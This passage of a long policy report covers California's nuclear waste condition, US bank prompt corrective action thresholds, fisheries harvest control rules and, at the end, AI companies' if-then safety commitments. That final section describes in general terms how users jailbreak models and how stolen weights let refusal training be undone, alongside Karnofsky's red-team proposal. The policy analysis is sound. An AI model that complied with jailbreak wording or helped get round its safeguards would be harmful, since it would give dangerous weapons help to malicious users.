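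The study requirement is a duty to review, so it does not bind the legislature. It does correct one side effect of the ban, which discouraged the state from collecting evidence about nuclear power. Calderon noted that state agencies agreed in 2021 that nuclear power counted as clean energy, but left it out of their models for 2045 because nobody could build new plants. The new law lets them include it while the ban remains in force.

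Another proposal, AB 1757, would exempt reactors of up to 20 megawatts, less than a fiftieth of the capacity of one Diablo Canyon reactor. In April 2026 the bill was awaiting reconsideration in committee, according to the Assembly Committee on Utilities and Energy's *AB 2647* (2026).

### Dry storage, new reactors and climate targets

Supporters of repeal say circumstances have changed since 1976. Companies can now move spent fuel from pools into sealed dry casks, a method the NRC has approved. This largely resolves the worry that reactors would run out of space for spent fuel. But casks are storage, and the law requires "permanent and terminal" disposal, so the commission could not count them as disposal unless the law changed. The 2008 bill would have had state agencies consider treating casks as a permanent solution.

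New reactor designs have a similar difficulty. Their supporters say that they are safer and produce less waste, but that waste would still need disposal. The Los Angeles Times reported in 1988, in *PUC Chief Puts Gas-Cooled Reactors on the Back Burner*, that the head of the state's utilities commission had already told developers of gas-cooled reactors that they too would have to wait for a solution to the waste problem.

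Climate policy is the bigger change. California aims to get all its electricity from zero-carbon sources by 2045, and reactors can run when there is little sun or wind. Penn reports that legislators now worry much less about spent fuel than about meeting this target. Opponents of new reactors say that solar power, wind and batteries are cheaper and faster to build, and that reactors would raise electricity prices that are already among the highest in the country.

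The 1976 condition covers only waste disposal, so this dispute has no bearing on whether it is met. If nuclear power has become more valuable since 1976, a legislator might reasonably accept more uncertainty about its waste, but only the legislature, not the commission, can lower the threshold for that reason.

### States that changed their conditions

According to Insurance Journal, five states have lifted bans on new reactors in the past decade, and 11 still restrict them. Four of the states that lifted their bans had conditions similar to California's.

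| State | Old condition for a new plant | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | A facility able to take the waste, and a benefit to ratepayers | Repealed in 2016 |
| Kentucky | A federally approved means of disposal | Since 2017, a plan for safe storage is enough |
| West Virginia | A working national disposal facility, and proof that the plant makes economic sense | Repealed in 2022 |
| Illinois | A federally approved means of disposal, or special permission from the legislature | From 2023, an exemption for reactors of up to 300 megawatts |

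Supporters of the changes in Wisconsin and Illinois emphasised low-carbon electricity, while those in Kentucky and West Virginia, both coal states, also wanted new industry and jobs. All four legislatures decided not to keep waiting for the federal government to solve the waste problem.

Kentucky's change is the most useful comparison for California because it kept a condition about waste but made it one that a builder can meet. A company can submit a storage plan to the NRC, which already approves dry casks, without waiting for Congress to choose a repository or for another state to accept one. But the change also removed the assurance that the waste would ever be permanently disposed of.

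## Capital thresholds that oblige bank supervisors to act

Since 1991, US law has required bank supervisors to take specified measures as a bank's capital falls, and normally to close the bank within 90 days once its capital is almost gone. Supervisors already had strong powers over weak banks, so the law mainly limited their freedom to wait. They largely obeyed it in the financial crisis that began in 2007, but most of the banks that fell below the thresholds failed anyway.

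A bank's capital is the difference between what it owns and what it owes. A bank with $100 million in loans and $92 million in deposits has capital of $8 million. If borrowers fail to repay $5 million, its capital falls to $3 million, but if they fail to repay $12 million, the bank owes $4 million more than it owns. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) then pays insured depositors, now up to $250,000 each, from a fund that banks finance.

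### Supervisors who waited

More than 2,900 American banks and savings institutions failed in the 1980s and early 1990s. *Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (2011), by the inspectors general of the FDIC, Treasury and Federal Reserve, put the cost of dealing with the failures of 1980–1994 at $197.6 billion.

Deposit insurance makes it dangerous to delay closing a weak bank. Suppose a bank has $1 million of capital left and makes a bet with an even chance of winning or losing $10 million. If it wins, the owners have $11 million. If it loses, they lose only their $1 million and the insurance fund loses the other $9 million. Supervisors also have a reason to let such a bank stay open, because closing it makes the loss certain, while waiting leaves some hope of recovery. A promise to be tough on weak banks is therefore time-inconsistent, meaning that supervisors have a reason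 to break it when the time comes to act.

Congress's auditors, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reviewed how supervisors had handled a random sample of 72 banks in three locations that were struggling to meet minimum capital standards at the start of 1988. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) concluded that supervisors should have been tougher in 37 of the cases.

Banks tended to recover better when supervisors took tougher action. Supervisors had taken the strongest action available at 15 of the 22 banks that rebuilt their capital and dealt with the cause of the shortage. They had held back at 14 of the 20 banks that did neither. The relationship was statistically significant, but supervisors may also have been firmer with banks that were easier to save.

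Supervisors told the auditors that they preferred to work with cooperative managers. They also worried that a formal order would scare off investors whose money the bank needed. They tended to wait until capital fell below the minimum before acting, although examiners had often noticed trouble long before. In reports written before 1988, examiners had identified serious problems with assets at 61 percent of the sampled banks and problems with earnings at 71 percent.

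GAO called capital a lagging indicator, meaning it moves only after trouble has started. It proposed "tripwires", each with its own required response. Weak management controls would trigger the first, before many loans had gone bad. Bad loans or poor earnings would trigger the next, and falling capital would trigger the last two. Supervisors could waive a response if they justified and documented the decision. The federal banking agencies agreed that capital was too narrow a focus, but they doubted that anyone could measure the quality of management and wanted to judge each bank on its own facts.

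### Five categories and a deadline

In December 1991 Congress adopted the capital part of this plan under the name "prompt corrective action". The law, in the U.S. Code's *Banks and Banking*, sorts banks into five categories and leaves the agencies to set most of the capital ratios. The table gives the ratios in force for national banks in June 2026, from eCFR's *Prompt Corrective Action* (2013).

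| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 capital | Leverage ratio | What becomes mandatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 8% or more | 5% or more | Nothing |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4% or more | No brokered deposits without an FDIC waiver |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 6% | Below 4% | No dividends or brokered deposits; a plan to restore capital, normally within 45 days; limits on growth, takeovers and new branches |
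| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 4% | Below 3% | Also limits on executives' pay and at least one further measure, usually including a sale of shares or a merger |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of assets or less | – | – | Closure, normally within 90 days; no payments on junior debt after 60 days |

Tier 1 capital is mostly shareholders' money, and total capital adds items such as some long-term debt. The first two ratios divide capital by assets weighted for risk, so a safe government bond counts for less than a business loan. The leverage ratio divides Tier 1 capital by all assets, unweighted. Brokered deposits, which a separate section of the law restricts, come through middlemen, and depositors tend to withdraw them quickly.

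A bank is undercapitalised if it misses any one of the ratios. The agencies later raised the Tier 1 thresholds from their original 6, 4 and 3 percent and added a fourth ratio, for common equity, with thresholds of 6.5, 4.5 and 3 percent. The other thresholds in the table have not changed since 1992.

Many of the restrictions on undercapitalised banks apply automatically when capital falls below a threshold. Closing a bank requires a decision by the supervisor, so the law sets a deadline for that decision. The supervisor can take a different action if it documents why that would work better and the FDIC agrees in writing. This gives a veto to the agency whose fund would bear the loss. The exception expires after 90 days unless the supervisor makes a new decision and the FDIC agrees again.

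If the bank is still critically undercapitalised on average during the quarter that begins 270 days after it crossed the threshold, the supervisor must appoint a receiver to take it over. The only exception is for a bank that is solvent, is following its plan and has sustainable or improving earnings and a falling share of bad loans. The heads of both agencies must also certify that they do not expect the bank to fail.

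Congress at first adopted some of GAO's earlier tripwires too. Section 39 of the same law required the agencies to set numerical standards for asset quality and earnings. In 1994, after concerns about the burden on banks, Congress dropped the numerical requirement and let the agencies issue guidelines instead. The agencies rarely used the guidelines to force a bank to change. Capital remained the main indicator that obliged them to act.

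### Fourteen good years, then a crisis

The law seemed to work well at first. GAO's *Deposit Insurance* (2007) counted 1,235 banks and thrifts in the three lowest categories in 1992 and only 14 in 2005. No bank or thrift failed between June 2004 and January 2007. FDIC officials later told GAO that banks often held extra capital to stay above the thresholds, so the rule may have prevented some trouble without being triggered. But GAO attributed the improvement partly to a strong economy, and the law's effect cannot be separated from the economy's using these figures.

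The financial crisis was a harder test of the thresholds. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) tracked banks from January 2006 to September 2010, during which 569 fell into one of the three lowest capital categories. By the end of the period, 270 had failed, 223 were still undercapitalised or on the FDIC's list of problem banks, and 46 had been dissolved at little or no cost to the deposit insurance fund, often through mergers. Only the remaining 30 had returned to health.

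Another 25 banks failed without ever being recorded as undercapitalised, which gave the auditors a comparison group. For each failed bank, they divided the FDIC's 2010 estimate of its cost to the insurance fund by the assets it had reported in the quarter before it failed.

| | Went through the procedure | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Failed banks | 270 | 25 |
| Median loss as a share of assets | 27.7% | 29.1% |
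| Average loss as a share of assets | 28.0% | 25.6% |
| Median assets | $263 million | $372 million |

After the auditors adjusted for differences in the banks' finances, such as bad loans and deposits, banks that had gone through the procedure cost the fund 1 to 3 percentage points less. This difference was not statistically significant.

This is strong evidence that the procedure did not make failures cheap, but it doesn't show that the law was useless. The comparison covers only banks that failed, so it leaves out any that the rule saved or led to hold more capital. The second group is also small and unusual. Its banks tended to be larger and may have had more capital but less stable funding.

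Supervisors kept to the deadline, closing 105 of 117 critically undercapitalised banks within 90 days and the other 12 within 129 days, according to the inspectors general. State officials, who often faced heavy pressure to keep a local bank open, could cite a clear legal threshold. FDIC staff told GAO that the advance notice gave buyers time to inspect a failing bank and led to higher bids.

Supervisors acted less consistently before a bank reached the thresholds, when they still had discretion, and many waited, as they had in the 1980s. GAO found that, of 252 banks that failed between 2008 and September 2010, 82.5 percent had been on a supervisor's watch list in the two years before they failed. The median time from listing to failure was 631 days. Yet in a separate group of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half received no enforcement action until the last 180 days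 before failure. That share fell to about 22 percent among banks that failed later.

### Why capital falls late

A bank's trouble usually begins with careless lending. Some borrowers later stop paying, which first reduces the bank's earnings and only later its capital. During a boom, this lending can look like success because risky loans bring in fees and interest before anyone defaults. Examiners have said it is hard to persuade a profitable bank that it has a problem.

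Accounting adds a further delay because the bank makes the first estimate of its own loan losses. It sets aside money for the bad loans it expects, which reduces its capital. Suppose a bank with $100 million in assets has a leverage ratio of 5 percent and is likely to lose $3 million on its loans. If it recognises the whole loss, its ratio falls to about 2 percent. If it estimates a loss of only $500,000, the ratio is about 4.5 percent, so the bank is still classed as adequately capitalised and faces only the limit on brokered deposits.

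A bank's quarterly report determines its official capital category unless an examination or a notice from the supervisor changes that category. A bank near a threshold therefore supplies much of the evidence about whether it has crossed. According to the inspectors general, 69 of 314 undercapitalised banks under FDIC supervision had to amend their reports, and most such amendments lowered the reported capital. The inspectors general did not treat every overestimate as dishonest, because property values were falling so fast that many loans were hard to value.

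At 190 failed banks, outside advisers valued the assets at a median of 36 percent below book value. The median failed bank reported equity of 1.76 percent of assets in its last quarter. A bank with $100 million in assets on its books and $1.76 million in equity would owe about $34 million more than it had if those assets were worth $64 million. The law required supervisors to close banks while they still had some capital, and the banks they closed often had some on paper.

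Supervisors also had very little lead time. Among 120 failed banks, the median bank became undercapitalised 107 days before it failed. The law generally gives a bank 45 days to submit a plan to restore its capital and the supervisor another 60 days to respond, so a typical failing bank could have had its plan approved two days before it closed. Of 108 failed banks that crossed the thresholds, 20 skipped the early stages and went straight from adequately or well capitalised to critically undercapitalised.

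### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a California bank for technology start-ups and their investors, failed on 10 March 2023 without becoming undercapitalised. At the end of 2022 it had $209 billion in assets, and its parent company had a common equity ratio of 12 percent, according to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024). A bank needs only 6.5 percent on that measure to count as well capitalised.

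Silicon Valley Bank's losses came from bonds rather than bad loans. While interest rates were low, start-ups deposited large amounts of cash, and the bank put much of it into long-term securities. When rates rose, those securities lost value. For example, a ten-year bond that pays 1.5 percent a year is worth only about 80 percent of its face value once new bonds pay 4 percent. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) adds that the bank had removed its hedges, which would have offset some of the loss.

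The bank did not have to deduct these losses from its regulatory capital while it kept the bonds. The rule reflects the fact that a safe bond eventually repays in full, so a bank that can wait loses no cash. But Silicon Valley Bank could wait only if its depositors left their money in place. Many had far more in their accounts than the insurance limit, so they had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. Depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day, according to the American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed*. That was nearly a quarter of the bank's deposits at the end of 2022.

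Kupiec (2023) told a Senate committee that the bank's regulatory reports were enough to show that, at market prices, it was probably insolvent by early March. An indicator that valued its bonds at market prices might therefore have given some warning, but no indicator that depends on quarterly reports could have responded to the run itself.

Federal Reserve supervisors had noticed other problems and raised concerns as early as 2018 about how the bank managed risk and its access to cash. The bank had about three times as many open concerns as the average bank in its supervisory group. Supervisors began an informal enforcement action in July 2022 but had not finished it when the bank failed eight months later. The Federal Reserve (2023) acknowledged that its supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix the weaknesses they found.

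Signature Bank in New York failed two days later. The FDIC had asked it in 2018 to improve its planning for a shortage of cash, and the bank still had not fixed the problems in 2023. The agency took its first enforcement action against the bank the day before it failed. The two failures cost the insurance fund an estimated $22.5 billion.

### Earlier warnings and their false alarms

In 2011 GAO surveyed 29 experts from banking, research and the regulatory agencies, and 23 wanted to change the rule. The three most popular ideas were to adjust the capital thresholds for each bank's risks, raise the thresholds for everyone, or add a second condition that did not depend on capital. Each would make supervisors act sooner, but also against more banks that were in no danger.

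The inspectors general's figures roughly illustrate the trade-off. Examiners rate each bank from 1 to 5 on its capital, assets, management, earnings, access to cash and exposure to market prices, and a bank with an overall 4 or 5 is a "problem bank". In the group of 120 failed banks, examiners gave that rating a median of 275 days before failure, while the banks became undercapitalised a median of 107 days before failure. A rule that made the rating a trigger for mandatory action would therefore typically have applied earlier.

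| Banks, January 2006 to March 2010 | Number | Failed by the end of 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Became undercapitalised | 489 | 291 |
| Rated a problem bank but never undercapitalised | 679 | 25 |

The earlier condition would have covered 25 more failures, but also 654 banks that survived. Not all of those survivors were false alarms. In a sample of 118 of them, 96 percent were already under formal enforcement orders, and some may have survived because of those orders. For such banks, a mandatory rule might have affected when supervisors acted more than whether they did. But a rating is a supervisor's judgement, so an official who wanted to avoid the required response could hesitate to give a 4.

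GAO tried a statistical model that estimated each bank's chance of failing from its capital, earnings, bad loans, securities, unstable funding and concentration of lending in a few sectors. Using data from early 2008, the model gave banks that later failed without first becoming undercapitalised an average 20 percent chance of failing within a year, compared with about 3 percent for healthy banks. Supervisors would still have had to choose a cut-off for acting, and a lower one would have caught more failing banks but also flagged more healthy ones.

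The model also shows how an indicator can fit the last crisis too closely. It counted large holdings of securities as a sign of safety because a bank can sell them quickly to raise cash, but Silicon Valley Bank's losses came from its securities. FDIC officials later raised the general objection with GAO that the warning signs of past crises may not matter in the next one.

Higher capital ratios would give banks more room to absorb losses without requiring a new indicator. But the experts warned that more healthy banks would fall below the threshold, and that banks might lend less or charge more for loans. Small banks find it especially hard to raise new capital. Higher ratios also do little about inaccurate accounts. Requiring supervisors to close banks at 4 percent tangible equity instead of 2 would add $2 of reported capital for every $100 of assets, compared with a median loss of $27.70.

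Adjusting the thresholds for risk would limit the burden to riskier banks, such as those that lend mostly to property developers. But this requires a reliable measure of risk, and supervisors tried and failed to develop one for concentrated lending in the 1990s.

After Silicon Valley Bank failed, Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, proposed that more banks adjust their capital for gains and losses on bonds they might sell (Bloomberg Law, *Fed Seeks Stronger Bank Rules While Detailing Oversight Lapses*). This would reveal some hidden losses sooner, but it would also lower the capital of banks with steady deposits whenever interest rates rose, even if they could comfortably hold their bonds until repayment.

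The FDIC tried a different kind of second condition in August 2023. Its examiners must now consider enforcement whenever a serious concern they have raised with a bank's board is repeated or still unresolved at the end of an examination cycle. If they decide against it, they must explain why in writing to their managers. The condition applies to whatever the examiners have found, so nobody has to predict what will cause the next crisis. At Signature, it would have required examiners to consider enforcement as early as 2019, though they could still have decided against it. The FDIC told GAO that it planned to make escalation mandatory.

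### Reform in 2026

The main rule still depends on capital. After GAO's 2011 report, the agencies set up a working group but decided not to ask Congress for other triggers. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the Federal Reserve to create a system of earlier intervention for large bank holding companies. The Federal Reserve proposed one in 2012 but never issued a final rule.

In March 2024 GAO recommended that Congress consider requiring triggers based on signs such as exposure to interest rates, concentrated assets and poor management. Congress had not acted by February 2026. GAO also asked the Federal Reserve to give its examiners measurable criteria for when to escalate a concern. On 7 August 2026 Federal Reserve staff said they were still evaluating their procedures.

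The FDIC has gone further, but its procedures still depend on the people who apply them. In June 2026, GAO recommended that the agency rotate the case managers assigned to each bank so that decisions about escalating problems would be independent and based on evidence (ABA Banking Journal, *Government watchdog agency suggests changes to FDIC supervision, HUD disaster recovery*, 2026).

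## Fishing quotas set by a rule agreed in advance

Many fisheries managers set catch limits with a harvest control rule, a formula that turns an estimate of the fish stock into a permitted catch. They agree on the formula before they know the estimate. Many of these rules adjust the quota gradually as the stock grows or shrinks. An international commission adopted such a rule in 2011 for southern bluefin tuna, which has since recovered from about 5 percent of its original level to 28 percent. The countries that fish for mackerel in the northeast Atlantic get scientific advice on the total catch every year, but they have not agreed on how to share it. Since 2010 they have exceeded the advised total by 39 percent on average.

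### From a stock estimate to a quota

Under the traditional approach, scientists estimate the size of a stock and governments then negotiate a quota. Each government has a reason to ask for a slightly higher quota, because its fishing crews feel a cut at once while the benefit comes years later. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Harvest Control Rules* argues that agreeing beforehand how quotas will respond to stock estimates avoids much of this bargaining.

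A typical rule uses two reference points. The target is the stock size that managers aim for, often the one that supports the largest sustainable catch. The limit is the size below which the stock may produce far fewer young fish. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the target is 1,000,000 tonnes and the limit is 500,000. At or above the target, the fleet may catch 20 percent of the stock each year. At or below the limit, it may catch nothing. In between,

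permitted share = 20% × (stock − 500,000) / 500,000.

| Estimated stock (tonnes) | Permitted share | Quota (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200,000 | 20% | 240,000 |
| 800,000 | 12% | 96,000 |
| 400,000 | 0% | 0 |

An all-or-nothing rule might instead allow a catch of 20 percent of the estimated stock if the estimate is above 750,000 tonnes, and no catch if it is below. An estimate of 760,000 tonnes would then give a quota of 152,000 tonnes, and an estimate of 740,000 would close the fishery. Under the sliding rule, the quotas would be about 79,000 and 71,000 tonnes. A small error in the estimate therefore does less damage under the sliding rule, and fishing companies gain less by disputing the estimate.

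Countries differ on whether fishing should ever stop entirely. New Zealand requires a rebuilding plan with a deadline when a stock falls below a "soft" limit, usually 20 percent of its unfished size or half the target, whichever is higher. It closes the fishery when the stock falls below a "hard" limit, set at half those levels. American federal guidelines require a similar rebuilding plan but set no level at which all fishing must end.

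Da-Rocha, García-Cutrín and Gutiérrez (2024), in *Identifying limit reference points for robust harvest control rules in fisheries management*, asked which rule a manager should choose if the model of the stock may be wrong. They assume the most harmful error within a set range. The best rule then cuts fishing more steeply and stops it at a larger stock size than a rule that assumes the model is correct. They suggest setting the limit at half the target, as in the example above, so that a stock 20 percent below target leads to a fishing rate 40 percent below normal.

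### Testing a rule on simulated fish

Before adopting a rule, analysts can test it by computer in a process called management strategy evaluation:

1. They build many models of the stock, including some that contradict the one they think most likely.
2. Each model produces the data that surveys and fishing boats would collect, errors included.
3. The candidate rule calculates a quota from those data alone.
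4. The simulated fleet takes its catch, the population changes, and the cycle repeats for decades.
5. The analysts compare the rules on catches, stability and the final size of the stock, and look for one that does acceptably across the models.

People who disagree about the stock can accept the same rule if the models include each person's view and everyone finds the result acceptable. They still have to agree on which models to include, how much weight to give each, and how much risk to accept. Koh and Sanguanmoo judged policies for new technologies by their worst result, but the tuna commission adjusted its first rule to give a 70 percent chance of reaching its goal, accepting failure in up to three out of ten simulated futures.

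### Southern bluefin tuna before and after the rule

The Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT) manages a single valuable species for members that include Japan, Australia and Indonesia. Kurota, Hiramatsu and colleagues (2010) explain in *Developing a management procedure robust to uncertainty for southern bluefin tuna* that the members struggled for almost a decade to agree on a quota. The members disagreed about the state of the stock and how to resolve the uncertainty, and they had no agreed way to turn scientific advice into a quota.

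The catch records were also unreliable. To correct them, CCSBT scientists assume that the main longline fleets caught between 1.24 and 2.66 times what they reported in each year from 1989 to 2005.

The commission began work on a rule in 2002 and adopted one, the Bali Procedure, in October 2011. *A scientific alternative to moratoria for rebuilding depleted international tuna stocks* (Hillary, Preece and colleagues, 2015) calls it the first fully tested rule for an internationally managed tuna stock. At the time of adoption, scientists estimated that the spawning stock was at 3 to 7 percent of its original size, low enough to close a fishery under New Zealand's hard limit. CCSBT's *Resolution on the Adoption of a Management Procedure* (2011) instead raised the quota by 1,000 tonnes for 2012 and aimed to rebuild the stock to 20 percent of its original size by 2035. The rule sets quotas for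 three years at a time and can normally change them by no more than 3,000 tonnes.

The resolution also changed the default. Before 2011, the members had to agree on a number to have any quota. Now the rule sets the quota unless the commission decides to depart from it.

| Year | Stock compared with its original level | Annual quota (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 3–7% | 9,449 |
| 2020 | About 20% | 17,647 |
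| 2023 | 23% | 17,647 |
| 2026 | 28% | 20,647 |
| 2027–2029 | – | 23,647 |

A second rule, the Cape Town Procedure, has set the quotas since 2021. CCSBT's *Bali Procedure (2011-2020)* gives its new goal as an even chance of reaching 30 percent of the original stock by 2035. Its formula is

new quota = current quota × (1 + *a* + *b*) × *c*,

where *a* depends on how many tuna longline boats catch per hook, *b* on the trend in breeding adults and *c* on the number of two-year-olds.

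To estimate the number of two-year-olds, scientists take a tiny tissue sample from live fish, release them and look for the same DNA in the next year's catch. In 2016 they sampled and released 2,952 fish. A year later they tested 15,389 and found 20 matches, which implies 2,952 × 15,389 / 20, or about 2.27 million two-year-olds. If the five-year average is between 1 million and 2.6 million, *c* is 1 and has no effect. An average 20 percent below the bottom of that range cuts the quota by 28 percent, while an average 20 percent above the top raises it by 5 percent.

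The rule calculates *a* from an index of catch rates averaged over four years, and *a* makes no change to the quota when the index is between 0.45 and 1.42. Suppose the stock is still below its goal, the index is 1.70, the number of adults is growing by about 3 percent a year, and *c* is 1. Then *a* is about 0.18 and *b* about 0.04. A quota of 20,647 tonnes would rise to about 25,000, but the cap on changes limits it to 23,647. The real calculation for 2027–2029 also reached the cap, mainly because of high catch rates.

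The formula does not use the commission's full stock assessment, which scientists carry out separately every three years, so a new assessment model can't suddenly change the quota. A new model can make a large difference. The Pelagic Advisory Council reports that an old model put western horse mackerel in the Atlantic below the stock's limit and led to advice for no catch, but a model introduced in 2024 put the stock near the level at which normal fishing can resume (PelAC, 2025).

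The 2026 assessment, which CCSBT summarises, estimates that the tuna stock is at 99 percent of the level that would support the largest sustainable catch, with a plausible range of 63 to 159 percent. Scientists expect it to reach the 30 percent goal by 2028, seven years early. The recovery is not due entirely to the rule, because the stock reached its low point in the 2000s, before the commission adopted the rule, and the correction for unreported catches falls to zero in 2006. But the commission was able to more than double the quota, from 9,449 to 20,647 tonnes, without stopping the stock from growing.

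### Exceptional circumstances

Because no set of simulations covers everything, the rule has an escape clause that lets the commission depart from the calculated quota because of information the rule does not use. The clause comes with a yearly review by a joint scientific committee, unlike the one Karnofsky suggested for AI developers.

The committee checks whether new data fall outside the range that covered 95 percent of the simulated results. It also looks for missing data, changes in how fleets fish, and catches above the quota. If it finds exceptional circumstances, it must decide whether they are serious enough to change the quota. If the quota may be too high, the calculated figure becomes the maximum, and an urgent new assessment determines the size of the cut. Under the instructions, the committee should not use the exceptional-circumstances clause for "tinkering".

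In 2012, for example, an aerial survey found very few young tuna, a count at the edge of the range used in the simulations. The committee asked for more analysis but left the quota unchanged, because the rule had coped with low numbers of young fish in testing.

High readings have caused disagreement too. In CCSBT's *Evaluation of exceptional circumstances* (2025), Australian scientists considered the latest catch rate exceptional or close to it. They thought boats might be keeping or targeting more small fish, which would raise the index, and they noted the index's large effect on the next quota. Japanese scientists, in a paper for CCSBT (2025), found no evidence of exceptional circumstances in the rule's data. A year later the committee found the newest catch rate exceptional, but it judged the risk to the stock low and kept its advice of 23,647 tonnes.

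This may have been the right decision, since other indicators were also positive. But every member gains from a larger quota, so it is easy for them to accept a suspiciously good reading. They would find it harder to accept a finding by the committee that the calculated quota is too high, because they would have to give up catch that the formula allows them.

### Do fisheries with such rules do better?

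Managers do not adopt harvest control rules at random, which makes the rules' effects hard to measure. A commission that can agree on a rule may also be better at collecting data and policing catches. A commission that adopts a rule after a collapse may see the stock recover simply because boats go elsewhere when there are fewer fish to catch.

The fisheries researcher Maite Pons compared tuna stocks around the world. In an article by ISSF, a seafood sustainability foundation, she argued that catch limits can control fishing better than closing an area for a couple of months, because boats can catch the same stock just outside the closed area. She also found that commercially valuable stocks tended to be more depleted, so in a simple comparison of management methods, an effect of price could look like an effect of a rule. Her argument supports catch limits whether they are set by a formula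 or by negotiation.

Other studies compare one rule with another. In one that Pew describes, done for a tuna commission, sliding rules generally left more fish in the sea than constant ones, with only slightly lower yearly catches. Sliding rules that allowed more fishing in good times needed sharper cuts in bad times, so catches varied more. These results help a commission choose a formula but don't show whether its members will obey it.

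### Mackerel and the problem of sharing

The European Union, the United Kingdom, Norway, Iceland, the Faroe Islands and Greenland all claim northeast Atlantic mackerel, and all ask the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) for advice on the total catch. But without an agreement on shares, governments set quotas for their own fleets. These quotas can add up to more than the advised total, so the combined catch can exceed the advice even if every boat obeys its own government. The excess averaged 39 percent from 2010 to 2025, according to ICES figures that Fiskerforum quotes.

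By 2025 the mackerel stock had fallen below its limit. ICES expected fleets to catch 755,143 tonnes that year, and its *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14* (2025) advised a catch of no more than 174,357 tonnes in 2026. In December the UK, Norway, Iceland and the Faroe Islands agreed on a total of 299,010 tonnes, according to the UK government's *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations* (2025). They assigned themselves 79.45 percent, or about 237,600 tonnes, which was 36 percent more than ICES had advised for all countries combined. The EU, which was not part of the deal, set a provisional quota based on the ICES figure.

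PelAC (2026) explains that the four governments' total of 299,010 tonnes came from a scientific calculation, which assumed that as many young fish would join the stock as in 2014–2024. The group that drafted the final advice used the poorer years 2017–2024, following new ICES guidelines for depleted stocks. The parties therefore disagreed about the science as well as how to divide the catch.

NewsIreland.EU's *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (2026) reports an expected 2026 catch of around 400,000 tonnes, more than twice what scientists had advised in 2025. Yet in September 2026 ICES estimated that the stock had risen to 3.2 million tonnes and recommended a catch of 352,938 tonnes for 2027. In Strong (2026), *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase*, Ian Gatt of the Scottish Pelagic Sustainability Group says the improvement vindicates the higher total. The Blue Marine Foundation,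 a conservation group, replies that the stock has fallen by 72 percent since 2016 and that governments came dangerously close to causing its collapse. The 2025 advice may well have been too pessimistic, but the governments could not have known that when they exceeded it.

The four parties have also asked ICES to test a long-term rule that would reduce the fishing rate in proportion to the stock whenever the stock was below a chosen threshold. They asked for tests with thresholds from 3 to 6 million tonnes. If the stock were 3.2 million tonnes, the full fishing rate would be allowed under a 3 million tonne threshold, but only 53 percent of it under a 6 million tonne threshold. The parties also asked what would happen if catches stayed 10, 20 or 30 percent above the scientific advice, although the actual average excess was more than 30 percent.

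The tuna commission settled its members' shares in a separate resolution at the same meeting that adopted its rule. Sharing remains contentious there too, and Mongabay's *Indonesia falls short in bid to increase its share of southern bluefin* (2025) reports that Indonesia failed to win a larger share in 2025. But the commission's members have had a growing quota to divide, while the mackerel countries have had to divide a cut. Another commission has agreed on a total for Atlantic yellowfin tuna but not on how to divide it, and catches have exceeded the total for twelve years, according to Bylett's *Still no agreement for yellowfin tun allocation* (2026).

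### When a stock becomes less productive

Reference points can go out of date. If warmer water kills more young fish, a target based on the past may be unreachable, and a fishing rate that used to be safe may be too high. Collie, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic harvest control rules for fish stocks with time-varying productivity*, simulated how three real stocks would have fared under different policies. They compared constant fishing rates with rates that changed with productivity, and fixed sliding rules with sliding rules that also changed with productivity.

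The sliding rules that changed over time kept more fish in the sea during poor periods and allowed larger catches during good ones. They worked best when shifts in productivity were clear and lasted for decades, and managers could respond quickly. When the number of young fish mostly varied from year to year, or assessments came late, a fixed rule did better because managers were less likely to mistake a few bad years for a lasting change.

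A rule that changes with productivity also needs an agreed method for deciding when productivity has changed. For mackerel, starting the comparison in 2017 instead of 2014 lowered the advised catch by 42 percent. If governments leave that choice open, they can agree on the formula and still negotiate the quota by arguing about which years to count.

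## AI companies' if-then commitments, 2023–2026

In September 2023 the AI company Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not get safeguards ready before its models became dangerous enough to need them. Other companies soon published similar policies. Anthropic wrote its own rule, judges for itself whether it has reached a threshold, and can change the rule with its board's approval, whereas the members of the tuna commission had to agree on theirs together. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the promise to pause with narrower ones that depend on what its competitors do. That November it reported meeting one of the policy's most serious thresholds, which did not by itself oblige it to stop.

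### Karnofsky's sample commitment

In his 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky works through one commitment in detail, for a model that gives advice on chemical and biological weapons. The indicator is how well the model can guide a malicious person through making and releasing such a weapon. The threshold, which he calls a tripwire, is the point at which that person would have a substantial chance of causing catastrophic damage with it.

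People can get around a model's training to refuse such requests in two ways, so the response has two parts. Users can "jailbreak" a model by finding wording that makes it comply anyway, so the developer may offer the model only where a determined person would reliably fail to get the advice. Thieves could copy the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and undo the refusal training themselves, so the developer may keep the model only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not release the model or even store it.

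The safeguards also need testing, and Karnofsky suggests that a "red team", perhaps from outside the company, should try to break them. Under his proposal, the developer would count the safeguards as adequate only if the team failed. The commitment thus depends on two judgements, whether the model is dangerous and whether the safeguards work, and a developer could get either wrong.

With Karnofsky's buffer, a developer responds before its model reaches the tripwire, probably by pausing further development until the safeguards are ready. His escape clause would release the developer from that pause if less careful rivals were about to overtake it.

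### Three company policies and a pledge in Seoul

Anthropic's first policy matched levels of capability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, modelled loosely on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, so the company was promising safeguards without knowing what they would require. When it announced version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had been hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away.

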